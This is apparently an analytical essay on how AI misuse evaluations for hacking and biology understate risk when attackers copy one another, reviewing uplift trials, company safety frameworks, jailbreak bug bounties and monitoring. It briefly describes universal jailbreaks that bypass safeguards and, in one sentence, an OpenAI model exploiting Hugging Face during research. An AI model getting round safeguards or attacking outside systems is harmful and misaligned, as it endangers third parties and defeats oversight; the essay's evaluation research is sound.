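AISI also estimates how long a task models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute calculated in February 2026 that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Testers can repeat these measurements on each new model within days, whereas a trial needs new participants every time. However, testing a model alone doesn't show how much it improves a person's performance.

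AI companies seem to rely more on tests of the model alone when they assess hacking than when they assess biology. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The card's cyber chapter covers tests of the model alone and efforts to break its safeguards. Anthropic's earlier card for Mythos Preview includes two uplift trials in biology.

### Competitions

Hacking competitions involve more people than most trials, but organisers don't usually decide at random who gets AI. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, by Hack The Box, a company that runs such competitions, compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a November 2025 competition with 36 challenges. Among all teams that made at least one attempt, those with agents had 3.2 times the success rate of those without. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the ratio was 1.7. Much of the larger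 gap therefore came from human-only teams that solved nothing.

IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams in this competition gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse. This is the opposite of the tentative pattern in the RAND trial. Because teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, it is hard to tell whether AI held the weaker teams back or whether weaker teams were more likely to use it.

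*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on 2,299 messages that contestants sent to an AI assistant. Many teams had planned to work alongside the assistant, but under time pressure they handed it whole tasks. Experts got better results from delegating because they wrote more detailed instructions. If criminals also delegate more when they are in a hurry, their methods may become more alike, since models tend to choose popular methods when they work without human direction.

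AI is making competition results harder to interpret, even in competitions that weren't set up to study it. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that contestants solved challenges faster than in earlier years and that more people attempted categories in which novices had rarely succeeded. It gives AI as the most plausible cause. Some academic studies are very small. Schachner and Wachter (2026), for example, followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent framework to attempt competition challenges.

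### A longer trial in biology

Biologists have run the most elaborate trials. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt five tasks related to producing a virus. The participants came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 access to only the internet. They chose their main measure of success in advance, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

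Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. AI users did better on some individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped.

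The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the central tasks, nearly three times the actual figure. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a trial of computer-based biology tasks, where novices could consult several models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, gives the trial's sample as 57 novices and the gain in accuracy as 4.16-fold. The two trials don't contradict each other, because answering questions correctly is easier than completing weeks of laboratory work, but a reader's idea of the danger would depend heavily on which one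 they read.

Hong and colleagues' participants were held back by the models' mistakes as well as by their own lack of manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reanalyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 do better, so the same trial might now produce a different result.

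Repeating the trial would be expensive. A member of the research nonprofit METR (2026) who helped run it puts its cost at $1.9 million and says four people worked on it for over a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial.

Researchers are also finding it harder to recruit people willing to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many programmers declined to join the study because they might have to do some tasks unaided. Their refusals probably made AI's benefit look smaller than it was. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone AI and varying the model. People with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This design measures how much more a new model helps than an old one,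 but not how much AI helps in total.

### What the designs hold fixed

Uplift trials usually keep participants from helping one another, because to measure what AI does for a person, each person's result can't depend on whether other participants had AI. Suppose 50 people have a model and 50 don't, and one of the AI users finds a solution that nobody would have found without AI. If the solution spreads to everyone, both groups score 50 out of 50 and the measured uplift is zero.

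*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, lists participants helping each other as a form of "cheating" in studies of individual performance. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging apps and let participants read online forums but not post on them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that existing evaluation guidelines do not adequately address effects that spread from one participant to another. Researchers treat these effects as a flaw to prevent, but in a criminal community they allow many people to carry out attacks using code that one person leaked.

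Most trials also exclude division of labour. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly gain information and help with problems, while organised groups can turn information into practical ability by pooling their skills and equipment. Suppose an attack has three steps and each person has a 20% chance of being able to do each one. Someone working alone succeeds 0.8% of the time. A team of three, which needs only one capable member per step, succeeds 11.6% of the time. If AI raises the chance per step to 30%, the lone attacker's rate rises by about 2 points, to 2.7%, while the team's rises by about 17 points, to 28.4%.

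A group might therefore benefit from the kind of partial progress that Hong and colleagues observed, even though it didn't help individuals finish. This is speculative, because their participants may all have got stuck at the same point, where a team would have got stuck too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) states that uplift in groups matters when groups are the threat. A few studies do use teams, including a 2024 biology exercise with 15 teams that found no significant uplift. But if the teams in a study can't buy tools or copy those of rivals, they are still cut off from any wider community.

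The studies' time limits also exclude later gains. Eight hours, or even eight weeks, may be too short for people to learn to use a model well. METR points out that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Both criminals and defenders would have that time.

Trials measure success, speed or accuracy, but not how much the solutions differ, so ten people who all use one method score the same as ten who each find their own. Participants also can't choose their own victim or goal, and those choices account for much of the functional variation among real attacks. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out uplift on routes the study didn't test. Another, who was working on a cyber study, worried that its tasks might not resemble real attacks, and said that uplift on unrealistic tasks wouldn't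 matter.

AI companies' safety policies describe attackers in similarly narrow terms. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in 12 companies' policies. Five companies did not describe a cyber attacker. The others mentioned people such as "a moderately skilled actor" (Amazon) or "unilateral actors" (OpenAI), and in some cases expert teams or states. Magic gave an unusually specific description of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. None of the descriptions mentioned a community whose members trade tools or copy one another.

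### When one success can be copied

An invented example shows how much copying can matter. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack separately, and AI raises each person's chance of success from 1% to 2%. A perfect trial would show that AI had doubled the success rate, but one extra expected success per 100 people might not seem alarming.

Now suppose that 1,000 other people will use the attack as soon as anyone gets it to work. The number of copiers then depends on whether at least one attempt succeeds. The chance of that among 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, without AI and 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, with it. AI therefore raises the expected number of copiers from about 634 to 867.

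AI therefore adds about 233 users instead of one, so the trial understates the absolute effect. But it overstates the proportional effect. The individual success rate doubled, while the number of users grows by only 37% because the group already had a good chance of at least one success without AI.

These numbers are close to those that maximize AI's absolute effect. If 1,000 people were trying instead of 100, at least one would almost certainly succeed without AI, so AI would add almost no copiers. If 100 people each had only a 0.01% chance, and AI doubled it, the expected number of copiers would rise from 10 to 20. AI adds the most copiers when a community is neither very likely nor very unlikely to succeed without it.

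The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which may be wrong for people who use the same model. If the model gives them all the same advice, they will succeed or fail together, depending on whether the advice is good. The table shows what happens if attempts without AI are independent but some attempts with AI are not.

| Situation, with 100 people trying | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Expected copiers |
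|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, all independent | 1 | 63% | 634 |
| With AI, all independent | 2 | 87% | 867 |
| With AI, ten groups of ten that succeed or fail together | 2 | 18% | 183 |
| With AI, everyone succeeds or fails together | 2 | 2% | 20 |

Each person's chance of success is 2% in all three situations with AI, so a trial would on average measure the same doubling in each. But if everyone depends on the same advice, the community's chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 2%. The community needs the equivalent of about 50 independent attempts to do at least as well as it did without AI.

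Real users are probably less dependent on one another than in the last row. They ask different questions, try different models and edit the answers, and some will keep trying their own ideas when the model's advice fails. But Hong and colleagues found that models often recommended the wrong materials for one task, and participants with AI were no more likely than those without it to request the right ones. If many people get such mistakes from the same few models, their failures are probably not independent.

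A trial would also need about 2,300 people in each group, by a standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%. In a trial the size of RAND's, with about 78 people using AI, there would be a one-in-five chance that none of them succeeded, even if their true success rate were 2%. Such a trial could therefore find no significant uplift even if AI caused an increase that could matter a great deal if others copied the result.

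### How tests of individuals can overstate danger

Isolating participants can also make AI look more dangerous than it is, because real offenders already have other help. A control group limited to web searches may do worse than a forum member who can download a working script or ask an experienced criminal. Paskov and colleagues found that trials allow control groups anything from basic searches to advice from human experts, and the measured uplift depends on that choice.

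Sperisen and colleagues note that unskilled attackers used to depend on better programmers for malicious code, and that Claude Code can now write it for them. This helps someone with no contacts a lot, but it helps members of criminal forums less, since they already had ready-made scripts. The forums' tutorials may also have covered some of the basics that AI taught novices in the RAND trial.

In the example of copied success, suppose a tool that does the same job is already in circulation. All 1,000 people can use that tool with or without AI, so AI adds no users. A trial of isolated individuals would still show that AI doubled their chance of success.

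Besides having a tool, offenders also need to find victims, get paid and avoid being cheated by their partners. If only 20 of the 1,000 copiers could do all that, the expected number of successful criminals would rise from about 13 to 17. Real copies can also have little reach, as with the first clear copycat of Shai-Hulud, which was downloaded only 825 times. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several such limits as advantages for defenders, including that attacks take time and that attackers have to operate illegally. It also lists advantages for attackers, who can choose their victims and need only one success.

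Practice targets also make attacks look easier. Nobody defended the systems in the RAND challenges, and Sperisen and colleagues think future tests should include people who can notice an attack and respond.

Tests of attackers also leave out what AI does for defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 people use AI to help identify deceptive emails or network intrusions. With AI, they raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions, and they seemed to retain some of what they had learned when they later worked alone. The study was small and covered only two tasks, so it can't show whether defenders gain as much as attackers.

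AI may loosen some limits on criminals more than others. A person who can get an agent to write and run an attack no longer has to find a skilled partner or trust a seller, so the lack of trust on criminal forums would be less of an obstacle. The agent doesn't make it much easier to turn stolen data into money, which Hughes and colleagues found was already one of the harder parts of the business.

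## How could evaluations account for attackers who share?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe how dangerous a model must be before the company adds safeguards, delays its release or stops developing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of these frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies mostly test for the dangers their frameworks describe. If a framework leaves out copying among attackers, that copying is unlikely to affect the company's decisions about a model, even if researchers know how to measure it.

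### What the thresholds count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI warns that such a model could sharply increase "the volume of existing cyberattacks". A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. At this level, OpenAI worries that "unilateral actors" could cause a catastrophe.

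High is therefore mainly about the number of attacks, while Critical is partly about their novelty. OpenAI considers novel operations the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Neither threshold clearly covers a case where a model helps one person write a worm and a thousand others then run it. The model would not have automated anything for those thousand people, and the worm might not be new.

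OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, has three tiers for cyber offence. The middle tier covers models that give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". This includes more than lone attackers, but it doesn't specifically address sharing, since a small organisation can keep its tools to itself.

The same framework's definition of severe risk includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, "arising from a single incident". A thousand copycats who each caused $2 million of damage would cause $2 billion in total, but no single attack would come near $1 billion. The definition has no explicit rule for adding up the damage from copycat attacks. OpenAI could still treat them all as one incident, or decide that the harm was severe anyway, since the definition gives these figures only as an example.

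Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none specifically about cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models into tiers by capability.

For the lower of the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that "individual users and relatively small teams" won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its policy also considers a wider population, made up of AI companies rather than attackers. Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, so what matters is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Similar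 reasoning applies to attackers, because the harm an AI model causes depends partly on what other people do with one user's results.

Anthropic came closer to this idea in May 2025, when it explained a change to its security standard. Its weapons scenario involved "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft of the model. A universal jailbreak is a method of bypassing a model's safeguards that works for many different requests, so one person who finds it can pass it on to everyone else.

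Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), these are qualitative descriptions of how a model could give people "uplift" towards severe harm or cause it by acting alone. Evaluators could consider copying among attackers when they apply such descriptions, but they wouldn't have to estimate it.

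### What counts as evidence

OpenAI starts with automated tests that it can repeat on each new model. A low score can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed it. So OpenAI also consults experts, asks people to attack the model's safeguards, and uses slower outside evaluations before making what it calls a "holistic judgment". It treats one round of test results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more from it. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may act as if the model has.

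OpenAI applied this rule to Astra, then an unreleased model. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It immediately tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. The process took 25 days, which is too short even to recruit people for a group trial.

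Critical is also OpenAI's highest level, so the thresholds can't distinguish between two models that both exceed it, even if one is far more useful to a criminal community. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed to go beyond its current framework. But the changes it described there cover monitoring, aligning and containing its own models, not how attackers share what a model produces.

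Anthropic's policy relies more on arguments than on particular test results. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report covering the threats it considered, the evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic could include copying in a report without changing the policy. If it didn't, an outside reviewer could object, because reviewers assess whether the information is sufficient and the reasoning sound. But full outside review is required only in some cases, such as when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

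Evaluations also depend on what attackers could do without the model. OpenAI calls a danger "net new" if people could not have caused it with the tools available without advanced AI, and suggests 2021 as a reference date. Another company's framework, which the Future of Life Institute also summarises, bases its thresholds on how far a model can "uniquely enable" a threat.

These rules can give opposite answers once people share what they make. Suppose someone uses AI to write a worm and then publishes the code. Compared with 2021, AI made the worm possible. But the next model doesn't uniquely enable anyone to use such a worm, because anyone can already download it. The 2021 comparison is better for estimating AI's total effect on crime, while a comparison with what is already available is better for estimating what one more model would add. A company that used only the second comparison could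 approve every new model even as the total harm grew.

### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and harm

OpenAI states that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence, but it defines its published tiers in words. A quantitative risk model would show how the estimate depends on each assumption. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

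Suppose 200 attackers each make five attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The 1,000 attempts would produce an expected 20 successes and $10 million of harm. If AI raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected totals rise to 30 successes and $15 million. A trial that tests people individually can measure this kind of increase.

Now suppose one of the attackers publishes an AI-written tool and everyone adopts it, including 300 newcomers. The newcomers are less capable and succeed only 1% of the time, but their 1,500 attempts add 15 successes and another $7.5 million.

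| Situation | Attempts | Successes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 20 | $10 million |
| AI helps the original attackers | 1,000 | 30 | $15 million |
| 300 newcomers copy the tool | 2,500 | 45 | $22.5 million |
| The same, but defenders block the tool after six months | 2,500 | 22.5 | $11.25 million |

The last three rows are consistent with the same trial result, a rise in the original attackers' success rate from 2% to 3%. The newcomers add more harm than AI's direct help does. But because everyone uses the same tool, defenders who learn to block it halfway through the year prevent half the harm.

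Variety would make that defence much less effective. If the attackers were spread evenly over ten equally good tools that had nothing in common, blocking one of them after six months would prevent only a twentieth of the harm, leaving about $21.4 million. A model that leaves out variety therefore can't show how much a defence will save.

Multiplying averages also hides whether attacks succeed at the same time. Forty-five break-ins have the same expected cost in this calculation whether they are spread over a year or happen on the same day, but 45 in one day could overwhelm the people who respond to attacks. Break-ins on the same day are also more likely to count as a single incident under OpenAI's definition.

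The number of copiers is probably the hardest figure to estimate. Many registered forum members never attack anyone, and a list of banned AI accounts may include several that belong to one person. In this example, doubling the number of newcomers would add another $7.5 million, more than AI's whole direct effect. A poor estimate of copying would therefore make the result unreliable, even if researchers measured individual uplift carefully.

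### Comparing a test with a crowd

Anthropic has published one design for measuring what a crowd can find collectively. The company runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and has had hundreds of participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, of developing an internal method to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined. The company would judge this by whether its own findings were more substantial in total than the participants'.

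It built an automated system and compared the results with those of bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October. The comparison covered safeguards against biological weapons, but a company could do the same for safeguards against cyberattacks.

Most uplift trials report how well people do on average. If only one participant succeeds, the average barely changes, even if many others could copy that person's method. A bounty can reveal that one success. If one person in a thousand can get around a safeguard, a test with 50 people has about a 5% chance of including someone who can, and a test with 500 has about a 39% chance.

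A bounty still only partly imitates a criminal forum. Participants earn money by reporting to the company, so they have a reason to keep their ideas from rivals. They also look for ways round safeguards, which is only one step towards an attack. As with malware, counting jailbreaks requires someone to decide whether two are really different. An automated system could produce hundreds of versions of one idea and still miss something that a single participant noticed.

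Trials with teams can show whether people benefit from dividing the work, which a bounty doesn't test. Organisers could also record each team's method, as studies of programming contests have done, to learn about variety.

A realistic test would also have to account for who can use a model. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, while approved security professionals can apply for three levels of less restricted access. These limits should reduce the number of attackers who can use the models' full abilities, but they don't apply to programs people have already made with the models. If attackers obtained an approved user's account or program, many more people could benefit from it than Anthropic had approved.

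### Monitoring, incidents and forums

Copying is easiest to observe after a model's release. OpenAI already uses post-release monitoring, market analyses and investigations of serious incidents to assess risk. It argues that monitoring may work better than pre-release testing for AI-driven manipulation of public opinion. The argument also applies to copying, since no laboratory test can show how a forum will react to a tool that doesn't exist yet. Monitoring comes too late to prevent the first release, but it can inform decisions about safeguards and later models.

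AI providers are well placed to notice when many accounts begin asking for the same kind of tool, but they have to compare activity across users to do so, which can conflict with customers' privacy. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a system for businesses that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep customers' conversations. Such a system could catch one customer's misuse as it happens, but it would need some lasting record of what it had flagged to follow a method as it spread from customer to customer.

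Providers also can't observe an attack once it no longer uses their model. Someone who copies a finished program may never open an account, and someone who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no record with a provider. Incident data can cover both cases, because investigators start with the victim. It can also show what attacks did and whom they hit, which a measure of functional variation requires. But incidents may appear long after the tool they depend on, as happened with most known ransomware based on Babuk's leaked code.

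Studies of forums can show why a method does or doesn't spread. Hughes and colleagues draw on a model by Anderson and others that divides the growth of a new kind of cybercrime into six parts:

1. The conditions that make it possible.
2. Barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill.
3. Ways to expand beyond early experiments.
4. Bottlenecks that slow this expansion.
5. Defenders who are absent or ineffective.
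6. Saturation, when competition limits further growth.

Uplift trials mostly measure whether AI lowers barriers to entry. OpenAI's High threshold concerns bottlenecks, but its tests focus on technical ones. Criminals may have more trouble managing customers or turning stolen goods into cash. A long archive of forum posts can show whether offenders overcome these obstacles and whether too many then compete for the same victims. The archive that Hughes and colleagues used covers more than 15 years, so it can also show whether a change began before AI.

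The prices of illicit AI services could be another sign of whether safeguards work. If anyone could misuse an ordinary account, few people would pay extra for one without safeguards, so a large premium would suggest that the safeguards worked. But prices could also rise because more criminals wanted access, or fall because a free model had become good enough. Advertised prices are unreliable too, because some sellers don't have the access they offer. Comparing the price of unrestricted access with the price of an ordinary stolen account for the same model would remove some of these problems, since changes in general demand should affect both.

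| Evidence | What it can show about variety | Typical speed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of a model alone | How many methods the model finds | Days | What people do with the methods |
| Trials with teams | Whether teams choose different methods | Months | Copying beyond the trial |
| Bug bounties | How many ways round a safeguard a crowd finds | Months | Attacks on real victims |
| Providers' monitoring | Whether many accounts seek similar tools | Days internally, months for the public | Other providers' models and copied programs |
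| Incident data | What attacks do and whom they hit | Months or years | Attacks that fail or go unreported |
| Forum studies | Which methods people discuss, sell or abandon | Months | Private groups |

Providers' monitoring is probably the fastest way to detect a spreading method, but incident data are better for finding out whether attacks on victims have become more varied. Combining them would be difficult because investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and providers often can't tell whether a request led to an attack.

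### Objections to testing groups

Cost is an obvious objection, but letting participants share adds little to it. Suppose researchers divide people into communities of 20 and give half of the communities an AI model. Each person has a 1% chance of success without AI and 2% with it, and anyone who succeeds shares the solution with the rest of their community. At least one person succeeds in 18% of the communities without AI and 33% of those with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 130 communities of each kind, or 2,600 people with AI and 2,600 without. A trial of separate individuals would need almost as many people, with 2,300 in each group.

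The eight-week biology trial cost roughly $12,400 per person, so at that rate the group trial, with 5,200 participants, would cost about $64 million. A hacking exercise should cost much less because it needs no biology laboratory, but it would still need far more participants than most trials have had. Researchers could choose easier tasks so that more people would succeed, but they would then learn less about the rare achievements that others are most likely to copy.

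Ethical objections are harder to resolve with more funding. A group exercise might teach hundreds of people to attack computer systems, and criminals would want to copy the most successful tool it produced. Researchers can use practice targets, restrict the exercise to vetted professionals, and keep the results private. These precautions make the exercise safer but less realistic, since vetted professionals have different skills and motives from members of a criminal forum.

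Tests that include AI agents can also affect outsiders. After one of its models exploited the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then required stronger isolation for such work. Isolation would also protect outsiders during a group exercise, but it would cut participants off from the markets and public code that real attackers use.

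Evaluations may be unable to reproduce a criminal market. Hughes and colleagues describe an environment with no outside investment, poor channels for information, and nothing to protect a new idea from predatory competitors. Paid volunteers who trust the organisers don't face these conditions, so they may share far more freely than criminals do. Researchers could try to imitate the distrust by letting participants cheat one another, but they would have to guess how often criminals do so. Studying real forums and incidents avoids this guess but gives up the random assignment that shows whether AI caused a result.

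Given these problems, there is a good case for continuing to test single actors and adding a safety margin. If a model can carry out a whole attack by itself, its developer doesn't need a simulated forum to know that the model is dangerous. Hughes and colleagues point out that the criminal underground rarely produces new kinds of vulnerability or other advanced techniques, which mostly come from academics, security companies and governments. Testing with skilled experts, or with a capable model working alone, may therefore cover the hardest technical steps better than testing with a crowd of typical offenders. Such tests are also quick enough to affect a release, as OpenAI's decision about Astra shows.

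But a test of one actor can't show how large the margin should be. Anthropic's policy once included a sixfold buffer in its testing method. The company replaced it with more general requirements in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set the buffer's size precisely. Copying makes the margin even harder to set, because the effect of copying depends on the community. In the earlier example with 1,000 potential copiers, the trial of individuals greatly understated how many attackers AI would add but overstated the percentage increase, so no single multiplier could correct both errors.

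A margin also can't show whether a model gives everyone the same method or each person a different one, so a company would apply the same safeguards either way. A large margin may be enough to decide whether to restrict a model, but defenders who need to know what kinds of attack to prepare for will still have to rely on monitoring, incidents and forums.
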